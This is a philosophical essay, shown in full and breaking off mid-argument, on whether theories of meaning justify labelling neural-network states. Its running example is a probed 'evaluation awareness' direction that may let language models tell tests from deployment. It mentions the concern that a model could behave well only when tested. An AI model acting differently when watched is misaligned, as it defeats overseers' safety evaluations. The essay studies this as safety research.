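# Do Philosophical Theories of Meaning Justify Attributing Content to Neural Network States?

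## What is being interpreted, and what a theory of content has to explain

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are programs that turn text into long lists of numbers and those numbers back into text. Interpretability researchers study these numbers and often describe them in terms of meaning and mind. They write that one list "represents Paris", that a model "believes it is being tested", or that a list one network passes to another "means" something. Each of these descriptions attributes content to a state of a computer. Content is what a state is about, and a state with content can be correct or incorrect.

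Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives words and thoughts their content. They developed their theories for people, animals and languages. The theories are harder to apply to a neural network, because training produced its internal numbers and nobody chose them to mean anything. The question is which of these theories, if any, would make the researchers' descriptions true.

### From text to activations

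A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. At this stage, the list for "bank" is the same in every sentence. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, weighted by relevance, so the list for "bank" soon differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. A list that the network computes at one layer while processing an input is called an activation. The model uses the final activation to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

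Weights are the numbers that govern this arithmetic. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in a huge body of human text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, distinguish this pretraining from posttraining, in which developers train the model further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

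A direction is a pattern across many activation values. Researchers can measure or alter the pattern's strength as one quantity. North-east on a map, for example, is a fixed combination of the map's two coordinates. An activation has thousands of coordinates, and many researchers suspect that its interpretable parts are usually combinations of this kind rather than single numbers.

Weights, activations, directions and output words could all bear content, though in different ways. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) compares weights to what a person believes even when asleep, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He compares activations to what a person is judging at a given moment. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, also distinguishes the content stored in weights from the content of activations. Mallory adds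 that distances between activations, as well as directions, may carry content, because attention computes with those distances. Output words, unlike all of these, belong to a public language.

Philosophers call the thing that bears content the vehicle. Finding a vehicle does not establish what it is about. This distinction is easy to miss because, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for the property in the world that the direction supposedly stands for.

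### Four claims about one state

The example throughout this report is the test-marking state, a much-studied direction that is stronger when a model is being evaluated than when it is in ordinary use, or "deployment". Safety researchers are interested in it because a model that could tell evaluation from deployment might behave well only in tests.

The recipe for finding it is short. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair announcing an evaluator ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:") and the other an ordinary user ("You are talking to a real user:"). They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences. With the sign chosen so that higher means more test-like (they subtract the other way round), the direction at a given layer is

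$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(e_i) - a(d_i)\big)$$

where $a(e_i)$ and $a(d_i)$ are the activations for the evaluation prompt and the deployment prompt of pair $i$, and $n$ is 16. After scaling $v$ to length one, they could score any new prompt by projecting its activation onto $v$, that is, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had earlier built their directions from the same kind of average difference.

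Heidari and colleagues tried the recipe on six open models. At the best layer of each model, a randomly chosen evaluation prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen real chat prompt more than 70% of the time. At least four different claims could be made about this result. The experiment directly supports only the weakest, which falls short of saying that the models know when they are being tested.

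That weakest claim is that the state carries information about testing, meaning that its strength depends statistically on whether a test is going on. This standard is easy to meet. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Information can also be present in a system without having any effect there. Signals leaving the retina already carry information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before it can readily use that information. Even information in a convenient form may go unused.

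Saying that the state represents testing is a stronger claim, because the state must then stand for testing in a way that can be right or wrong. Millière and Buckner find that theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions: the state reliably carries the information, and the system uses that information to guide what it does next. Researchers check the first condition with probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property off activations) and the second with interventions (altering an activation and observing what changes downstream). On Millière and Buckner's account, a state that passes both checks might still be only a causal step between input and output. To be a representation, the state also needs a standard of correctness, which neither check supplies.

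A system can represent that it is in a test without believing it, for example when it is only supposing so or tracking what a character in a story thinks. To believe it, the system has to take it as true and be ready to act accordingly.

The last claim concerns the output. If a model prints "this looks like a test", the sentence means that this looks like a test, because that is what those words mean in English. It would mean the same if the model had copied it from a novel. Nor does the sentence have to keep step with the state inside. Across all six models and every layer, Heidari and colleagues found that the strength of the direction barely predicted whether a model's answer showed awareness of a test, with a rank correlation that never exceeded 0.19. (The answers seldom showed any, which leaves little for a measure to predict.)

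Careful researchers also conflate these claims. In the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic defines "latent evaluation awareness" as the condition in which methods that read a model's internals "suggest the model thinks it's in an evaluation". The methods detect information, while "thinks" attributes a belief, and the definition gives no argument for moving from one to the other. The word may be harmless as a label for a measurement, but a reader who takes it literally has accepted two further claims.

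### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers's distinction between conceptual and propositional interpretability shows how much separates information from belief. Conceptual interpretability identifies which concepts are active in a system, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. Propositional interpretability identifies the system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the bridge is large, and an attitude is a stance toward it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. Some current methods can identify propositions, at least in small artificial domains. Chalmers cites probes that read from a network trained on the board game Othello whether there is a black tile on a given square. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate directions, are better suited to finding concepts.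 Chalmers illustrates why concepts are not enough with a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active. The list of active concepts is the same whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

Even if we knew the proposition, we would not know the system's attitude toward it. A system might believe that a war has broken out, or it might have that as its goal, and a safety researcher would want to know which.

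The test-marking state has the same two gaps. Even if it is a concept of testing, that concept would be active whether the model represents "I am being tested", "this is no test" or "the user's daughter has a test tomorrow". And even if the proposition is "I am being tested", the model might be judging it true or only considering it as one possibility among several.

A direction may not even be a concept. Chalmers discusses one that Anthropic's researchers labelled "sycophancy" because it was active when the model flattered its user. People can flatter without having any concept of flattery, so the direction may mark a trait of the system rather than a topic it represents. Similarly, a direction that is active during tests could be a feature of how the model processes tests without being *about* testing.

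Chalmers defines generalized attitudes that do not require a mind, in response to the objection that a network cannot have attitudes because it has no mind. A thermostat, for example, has in some thin sense a representation of the current temperature and a goal temperature, and we can explain its behaviour in those terms without claiming that it has a mind. Such attributions are easier to defend, but also weaker. Defending "the model believes it is being tested" in this thin sense does not justify conclusions that depend on the richer sense of belief, which does require a mind.

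### What a state means, and what makes it mean that

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether the state means "I am being tested" or something more modest. To settle this, they need to separate two questions, because "theory of meaning" can refer to an answer to either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* calls an answer to "what does this symbol mean?" a semantic theory, and an answer to "in virtue of what facts does it mean that?" a metasemantic theory. It compares them to two projects an anthropologist might have. One is to record which table manners are polite or rude in a particular group. The other is to explain how any act, in any group, comes to be polite or rude.

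In Chalmers's examples, the claim that "+" means addition is semantic, and the claim that it does so because of how a community uses the sign is metasemantic. Likewise, the claim that a certain neuron represents edges is semantic, and the claim that it does so because edges cause it to fire is metasemantic. A label on a direction is therefore a semantic claim, and it rests on a metasemantic assumption that is usually unstated. Researchers who label a direction by the inputs that activate it assume that causes fix content, while those who label it by what happens when it is amplified assume that effects do. The two methods can produce different labels, and more data of either kind will not settle which label is right. Settling that requires a theory of content, which is an account of the facts that give a state its content.

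Such a theory has to meet three demands.

A theory of content must allow for misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner use the stock example of a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, then its content is "fly or bee", and the frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for things that are on the right. The visual system carries exactly as much information as before, so a theory that mentions only information cannot identify the error. Similarly, if a student's homework question sets off the test-marking state, a theory should at least allow for the possibility that the state is wrong.

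A theory of content must also determine which of several candidate contents a state has. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object, or part of a texture. Baker and colleagues observe that on a purely informational view, it represents all three. Some indeterminacy may be tolerable, since a frog may have no state fine-grained enough to distinguish "fly" from "small dark food". But a theory that cannot determine whether a network's state represents "I am being tested" or "this is a multiple-choice question" cannot help anyone decide whether to trust a safety evaluation.

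The content also has to matter to explanation. This requirement is less obvious, because every step in a network is arithmetic that would proceed the same way whatever the numbers were about, so content can seem to explain nothing further. Williams and colleagues describe content as the external condition that makes sense of the causal interactions among vehicles. Chalmers concedes that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but argues that it may be too complicated for people to follow, will not give the system's reasons, and may miss generalizations. If a model refuses to delete files in a hundred differently worded scenarios, "it represented each as a test" would give a single explanation for all the refusals, whereas tracing the arithmetic would give a separate one for each. A theory of content has to show how such an explanation could be true, which is a separate question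 from whether it is true in this case.

### Original and derived content

The word "Paris" is about a city because people use it that way, and a fuel gauge is about fuel because its designers meant it to be. The word and the gauge have derived content, which means that other minds or a language community give them their content. A state has original content if its content doesn't depend on any interpreter. Human thought is the usual example, since deriving the content of every thought from somebody else's thoughts would lead to an infinite regress.

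A model's output words are good candidates for derived content. Millière and Buckner survey several philosophers who hold that the words inherit their meaning from the human text in the training data. One of them, Borg, argues that the outputs have ordinary linguistic meaning through deference to the community of speakers, even though the models lack original content.

The content of activations is harder to explain, because no community of speakers uses the test-marking direction to communicate, so it has no convention to inherit. A researcher could stipulate what the direction means, as people might agree that a knock on the wall means "dinner". But then the label could not be mistaken, and reading the direction would reveal only what the researcher had put there. Anyone who hopes to *discover* from a model's activations that it takes itself to be in a test needs the direction to have that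 content before it is labeled. The content need not be original in the fullest sense. It may depend on the goals of the developers who trained the model, much as the gauge's content depends on its designers, but it must be independent of the person reading the activations.

### Four readings of the test-marking state

Four rival readings fit most of the prompts on which researchers have measured the state.

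The reading that makes the state matter for safety is "I am being tested." It is also the most demanding reading, because it involves both reference to the model itself and a grasp of what a test is.

"This prompt is artificial" requires neither. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) lists the directions that its researchers suspected of supporting evaluation awareness, with labels including "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The model mentioned tests less often when the researchers suppressed these directions, but also when they suppressed directions built from an explicit contrast between testing and conversation, so the experiment does not separate the two readings. Standard scoring methods do not separate them either. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026)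 uses a rubric that gives 10 out of 10 for evaluation awareness to a model that says unprompted, with reasons, that it is in a safety test, and at least 7 to one that says unprompted that the scenario is fictional. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts a belief that one is in "an artificial scenario" as evaluation awareness.

"This text has benchmark formatting" is a weaker claim still. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models, often multiple-choice. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual chat, then tested it on real users' requests rewritten in benchmark format. It classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. A second probe, trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently, misclassified only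 7.2%. The first result is strong evidence that the usual kind of probe detects layout. The second suggests that the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, also carries some information beyond layout, although the second probe may simply have learned to tell the source datasets apart.

If the content is "text typical of benchmarks comes next", the state is about the model's output rather than its input. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and Chalmers considers it a tricky question whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. Two findings give the output reading some support. Heidari and colleagues found that activations already separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in models that have had only pretraining, though less well than after posttraining. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview often stores information about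 its forthcoming response at the token just before that response begins, and Anthropic's researchers looked for latent awareness at that token.

The readings differ in their truth conditions, that is, in how the world must be for each to be true. Cases that pull them apart are easy to construct:

| Situation | "I am being tested" | "This prompt is artificial" | "This text has benchmark formatting" | "Text typical of benchmarks comes next" |
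|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers run a multiple-choice benchmark | true | true | true | true |
| A student pastes in a multiple-choice homework question | false | false | true | true |
| A teacher asks, in plain prose, for ten exam questions | false | false | false | true |
| A user sets up a role-play at an invented company | false | true | false | false |
| Researchers replay a genuine user's request as a test | true | false | false | false |

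If the state is strong when the student pastes in the homework, it is wrong on the first two readings and correct on the last two, even though the measurement is the same in each case.

The direction a probe finds can depend on how its prompts are worded. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions from 36 combinations of wording for "evaluation" and "deployment" while keeping the task text identical. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost parallel (cosine similarity 0.9995, where 1 is perfect alignment), while those from different wordings had an average similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Noël presents this as a finding about the method and takes no position on whether models represent evaluation. But it means two laboratories can each report a direction for evaluation awareness and be studying different vehicles.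 A theory of content might correctly assign "I am being tested" to one and "this text has benchmark formatting" to the other.

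## What probes and interventions show about content

Researchers usually support a label such as "evaluation awareness" with both a probe and an intervention. A probe alone could show what a state is about only if states are about whatever they reliably indicate. That idea has a long history in philosophy, and its well-known flaw is that it cannot easily explain how a state could misrepresent something.

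### Informational semantics and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske gave the idea its classic form in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if the probability of a fire, given the smoke, is one. The simplest informational theory of content adds that a state represents whatever it carries information about. The theory suits neural networks because it requires only probabilities, not an interpreter or a mind.

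However, Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that information in Dretske's sense is factive, meaning that nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one. If a state's content were simply the information it carries, the state could never misrepresent anything.

We could relax the requirement of certainty and ask only for correlation. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

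$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$, the entropy of $X$, is the average uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $Y$. This measure tolerates exceptions, but it is symmetric, so if smoke represented fire, fire would also represent smoke.

Correlation does not allow for error either, as the case of the frog and the bee suggested. Suppose an animal has what we are inclined to call a "cat" state. It meets 50 cats and 50 foxes, and the state fires for every cat and for the five foxes it sees at dusk. When the state fires, the probability that a cat is present is 50 out of 55, or about 91%, while the probability that a cat or a fox at dusk is present is 100%. So the state indicates the disjunction more reliably than it indicates cats, and if it means what it indicates best, it means "cat or fox at dusk". In that case, the state was not mistaken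 when it fired for the five foxes. Any other apparent mistake can become part of the content in the same way. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as the disjunction problem in *Psychosemantics* (1987).

Dretske argued early on that a state's content depends on what it indicates while the animal is learning, so later misfires count as errors. Fodor objected that if a fox had appeared at dusk during the learning period, it would have set off the animal's state for cats. Fodor's own account relies on a one-way dependence. If cats stopped setting off the state, foxes would stop too, but cats would still set it off if foxes stopped.

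This proposal could support the wrong reading of the test-marking state. Homework questions may activate the state only because tests do, in which case it is about tests. But tests may activate it only because they look like benchmarks, in which case the dependence runs the other way and the state is about layout.

A probe's error rate cannot show which of these possibilities is true. When Devbunova's probe classified real users' requests in benchmark format as evaluations, it was wrong according to the labels Devbunova chose. That doesn't mean anything in the model was wrong, because the state the probe was reading may never have been about evaluation.

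### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding formalises each condition and gives a test for it, but presents the three as building blocks for a theory of content rather than a complete theory.

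We divide a network at some layer. The lower part turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the upper part turns $h(s)$ into an output. A task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is.

Researchers test for information with a probe $g$, which takes $h(s)$ and returns a probability for each possible value of the property $Z$. The probe's average loss is its penalty for giving low probability to the right answer. The expected loss cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so

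$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - \text{loss}.$$

If half the prompts in a collection are tests, $H(Z)$ is one bit. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits on new prompts would then show that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a prompt is a test.

To test for use, researchers remove the information and check whether performance suffers. They need an intervention $a$ that makes every suitable probe for $Z$ less certain while hardly affecting the probes for any other property $Y$:

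$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big), \qquad D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The output must also get worse in the way we would expect from losing this particular information. In Harding's example, a model continues "the man with the children" and puts 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing information about singular and plural leaves the model at 50% for each, it was using that information. If the model instead moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has disturbed something else.

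Nobody knows how the upper part of the network decodes the activation, so the definition uses "suitable" probes as a stand-in for that part. Harding suggests restrictions, such as using only linear probes or the smallest probe that succeeds, because a very powerful probe might compute the property rather than detect it in the activation.

The test for misrepresentation starts from a failure. Suppose that the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it is treating "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher moves the activation so that the probes come closer to the true answer $p_Z(s)$, which here is "noun", again without disturbing other properties:

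$$D_{KL}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{KL}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

If BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the activation had misrepresented the word.

Harding's test for misrepresentation improves on informational semantics, because an error has to show up in what the system does and not only in the researcher's labels. Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of a similar list of conditions because a system can succeed with an incorrect representation or fail with a correct one. A driver whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways will do well on the highways, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. These examples show that Harding's test can miss errors, but they also assume that a map can be wrong, which is all the misrepresentation condition requires.

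A more practical difficulty is removing one property without disturbing others. One common method deletes the directions that linear probes use to detect the property. Harding points out that this also disturbs any other property whose directions overlap with the deleted ones, and some overlap is inevitable once there are more properties than dimensions. If researchers cannot separate two correlated properties at all, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

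### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiment that combines a probe with an intervention uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorization could not explain this, because a version whose training games used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

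Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only weight the activation's values and add them up, were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are slightly more complex, were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

For the intervention, they adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 boards that could occur in a legal game, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Over another 1,000 that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

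The nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself, without the network having done so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely ruled this out by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view. A linear probe was then right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white. Black discs are "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so to recover the colour a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, with 0.10 errors per board compared with a baseline of 2.72. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested the original network and again found that the linear probe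 was 99% accurate. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found further support when they trained seven families of language model on the game.

Othello-GPT comes close to meeting all three of Harding's conditions. Probes show that its internal states carry information about the board, and interventions show that the network uses this information. The interventions also produce something very like misrepresentation, since the altered state fits a different board from the one in the actual game and leads the network to make wrong predictions. Harding's own test would instead start with a mistake the network makes without intervention and correct it. A second version of the network, which Li and colleagues trained on championship games, would provide many such mistakes, because 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal.

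The impossible boards help narrow down the state's content. In ordinary games the moves so far determine the board, so a state that correlates with a board correlates just as well with the set of move sequences that produce it. No legal sequence produces an impossible board, yet the network still predicted the moves that would be legal on one. This is much easier to explain if the state stands for discs on squares than if it stands only for a kind of move sequence.

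The interventions show less about how the network normally arrives at its answer. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work suggests that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Altering this representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors per board. So the network uses its board representation but apparently also has other ways of finding legal moves.

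### Tracing "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris"

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model stores facts. For the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", researchers give the model everything up to "in" and record its activations. They then add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer predicts "Paris". They repeat the noisy run many times, restoring a different original activation each time, to see which ones bring "Paris" back. Meng and colleagues found that activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, were especially effective. By changing weights there, they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in response to differently worded prompts.

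However, Meng and colleagues report that each edit works in only one direction, so linking a landmark to a city and linking that city to the landmark require separate edits. A model edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" may therefore fail to mention the tower when someone asks about Rome's famous landmarks.

This weakens the claim that researchers have located the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is where the Eiffel Tower is" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but the edited state supports only one of them, so it looks more like a one-way link between two names. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for propositional content. The failure doesn't rule out such content, though, because people also recall many facts more easily in one direction.

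Harding raises a more general problem for methods that move activations from one input to another. Researchers who use them must assume that the transplanted activation represents the property correctly and matches the original in every other respect. Causal tracing restores a whole activation, which may bring back information about the tower's height and builder as well as its city. The method therefore gives better evidence of where something important happens than of what the activation there is about.

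### Directions, neurons and the search for the right vehicle

A successful intervention does not show that researchers have found the one direction that a network uses. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of Othello-like games. One pair combined ordinary Othello with a version that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The probe directions for these two games had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67 (an angle of roughly 48 degrees), but interventions using the ordinary Othello directions worked almost as well in the other game as interventions using that game's own directions.

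Geometry explains at least part of this. If two directions are 48 degrees apart, pushing an activation along one also pushes it two-thirds as far along the other. Noël found that differently worded prompts yield directions for evaluation about 68 degrees apart, so pushing along one of these would still push the activation more than a third as far along the other. Two laboratories with different directions might therefore steer a model in much the same way, but only an experiment could show whether they do.

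Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled probes. Rotating the activations themselves also let the network continue a game in the other notation, except at the last layer. The two versions therefore share an arrangement of directions rather than any particular direction. If both represent the same board, then a direction gets part of its content from its relation to the others.

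The vehicle also doesn't have to lie in a single layer. Li and colleagues found that when they altered only one layer, later layers partly undid the change by using unaltered earlier activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. Researchers may be able to decode the board state from one layer but have to alter several to control it.

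Researchers also disagree about whether to look for directions. The obvious alternative is the individual neuron, a single value that the network computes inside a layer. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. Depending on the experimenter's settings, an autoencoder can find one broad feature or several narrow ones, a problem that Williams and colleagues discuss as "feature splitting". There is no principled way to choose between the results.

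Recent work has made neurons more attractive to study again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can account for a model's computation with about as few neurons as autoencoder features, using neurons from the multilayer perceptron, which is one part of each layer. Neurons are also already part of the network, whereas an autoencoder is a second model that researchers have to train.

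This debate is about which parts of a network are vehicles, the things that carry content, and settling it would not determine what they mean. Even a neuron that fired only for cats and for foxes at dusk would raise the disjunction problem, since it could represent cats or it could represent cats-or-foxes-at-dusk. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network, and suggest judging each division by how well it supports explanation and control for a given purpose.

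The choice could still matter for the test-marking state. A direction built from an average difference can combine many neurons. If one neuron responded to lettered answer options and another to invented company names, the direction as a whole might have no single content, and researchers would do better to study the neurons separately.

### What survives for the test-marking state

A probe trained to separate benchmark questions from casual chat meets the information condition for all four readings of the state, because all four are true of a benchmark question in a test and false of a casual chat. Only prompts for which some readings are true and others false can separate them. Devbunova trained the second probe on such prompts, but its success does not show that the original direction was about anything beyond layout. A prompt that pairs a real customer's message with a notice that graders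 will score the reply could separate "I am being tested" from "this prompt is artificial".

No probe can detect a test that leaves no trace in the text. A trained model's activations depend only on its input. If researchers replay a user's request word for word, the activation is the same in the test as it was in the original conversation. In terms of mutual information,

$$I(\text{testing}; h) \leq I(\text{testing}; \text{text}).$$

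There is also always a set of texts that predicts the state perfectly, namely the texts that activate it. Whether the model is being tested can predict the state no better, and in practice will predict it worse. A theory that assigns content by strength of correlation will therefore always favour a property of the text over a fact about the model's situation, which is the disjunction problem again. The state can mean "I am being tested" only if something besides correlation determines its content.

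Interventions can show that a state affects behaviour, as Anthropic's suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for the directions it suppressed. By Harding's standard, that experiment does not yet show that the model was using information about *testing*, because directions for fictional content had a similar effect. A stronger experiment would suppress the state and check that probes for fictional content and layout still gave the same readings.

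How the behaviour changed would also matter. If strengthening the state in an ordinary conversation made the model produce lettered answer options, that would support the reading "text typical of benchmarks comes next". If it made the model more careful about deleting files but didn't change the style of its answers, both that reading and the one about formatting would lose support. "I am being tested" and "this prompt is artificial" would remain possible, since either might change the model's behaviour in the same way.

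Harding's test for misrepresentation could be applied to the student's multiple-choice homework question, where the readings differ on whether a strong state is wrong. If the model answers with only a letter, researchers could weaken the state and see whether the answer improves. If the model then explains the solution, the student is better off, which suggests that the state was wrong. But if the task is to predict the text that usually follows such a question, the letter alone may have been the better output, and weakening the state made the output worse. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, so whether the state was in error depends on which task counts as the network's own. Teleosemantic theorists try to answer that question by looking at how the network was trained.

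## Truth-conditional accounts and the problem of reference

Whether the test-marking state is wrong about the student's homework depends on its truth condition. Philosophers and logicians have developed precise theories of truth conditions for sentences. We can use these theories to specify each reading of the test-marking state exactly, but some further fact must determine which reading is correct.

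### A theory of truth for activations

Understanding the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" means, at least in part, knowing that it is true if snow is white and false otherwise. Davidson (1967) built a theory of meaning on this idea in *Truth and meaning*, using a method that the logician Alfred Tarski had devised to define truth for formal languages. The method starts from axioms about words. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, "Schnee" refers to snow, "x ist weiss" is true of all and only white things, and replacing "x" with "Schnee" makes a sentence. It follows that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. A finite list of such axioms can yield a truth condition for every sentence of a language, including sentences that nobody has used yet.

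Tarski required the words on the right of "if and only if" to translate the sentence on the left. Davidson could not require this, because he wanted to explain meaning in terms of truth, and translation presupposes sameness of meaning. He required only that each statement of this kind be true, which seems too weak. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green.

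Davidson replied that the axiom for a word has to work in every sentence that contains the word. A theory that links "Schnee" to grass will wrongly count "Das ist Schnee" as false when a German speaker says it while pointing at fresh snow. He also treated the theory's statements of truth conditions as laws, which have to hold even in situations that never come about. If snow had been black, "Schnee ist weiss" would have been false even if grass had still been green.

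Researchers could write a truth-conditional theory for activations. Chalmers describes probes by Feng and colleagues that detect a vector for a person's name, a vector for a country, and whether the network has bound the two. Suppose one vector refers to Greg, another refers to Italy, and binding a person to a country stands for living there. Then an activation that binds these two vectors is true if and only if Greg lives in Italy. But this result depends on these axioms, which come from the labels researchers gave to the probes' training examples.

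The test-marking state is harder to interpret. If every test in a laboratory's data has benchmark formatting and no ordinary chat does, "the state is true if and only if the model is being tested" and "the state is true if and only if the text has benchmark formatting" fit the data equally well. Davidson's point that axioms constrain one another doesn't help much, because nobody has shown that this direction combines with others into anything like a sentence, so a mistaken axiom wouldn't cause errors in other sentences. Davidson also demands that the theory's statements be laws, which means they must hold for other prompts too. But if the state follows formatting in those prompts, the disjunction problem returns, since the state could be about formatting, or about testing and often wrong.

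### Sets of possible worlds

Another approach treats the content of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. Lewis (1970) gave a more detailed version in *General Semantics*. He asked what a meaning does and then looked for something that does it. The meaning of a sentence determines whether the sentence is true, given the facts and the context. A function can do this by taking the facts and the context as input and returning a truth value. Lewis called such a function an intension. Its input, an index, lists a possible world, a time, a place, a speaker, an audience, any objects the speaker is pointing at, the preceding discourse and the values of any variables.

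If we treat an activation like a sentence, we can write two of the readings of the test-marking state as functions from an index $i$ to 1 (true) or 0 (false):

$$f_{\text{test}}(i) = 1 \iff \text{someone is testing the speaker of } i \text{ at the time and world of } i$$

$$f_{\text{format}}(i) = 1 \iff \text{the preceding discourse of } i \text{ has benchmark formatting}$$

The formatting function depends only on the text, while the testing function depends on facts about the speaker and the world. This distinguishes the two readings precisely, but both functions exist whether or not any network has a state with either content.

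Lewis was explicit about this limit. In his version of the distinction between semantic and metasemantic theories, he separated the description of possible languages, as abstract systems that link symbols to aspects of the world, from the description of the psychological and social facts that make one such system the language of a particular person or population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote, and *General Semantics* is almost entirely about the abstract systems. Attributing content to an activation requires both a function and some fact that makes it this activation's function.

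Lewis also warned against mistaking translation for semantics. Some linguists of the time explained what sentences mean by translating them into a vocabulary of "semantic markers", which Lewis called Markerese. But someone could know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing when the sentence would be true. An English label on a direction is also a translation. It seems more informative than Markerese because we already understand English, but it gives the direction's truth condition only if the translation is correct.

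The central argument of this section is short:

1. On a truth-conditional theory, contents are truth conditions.
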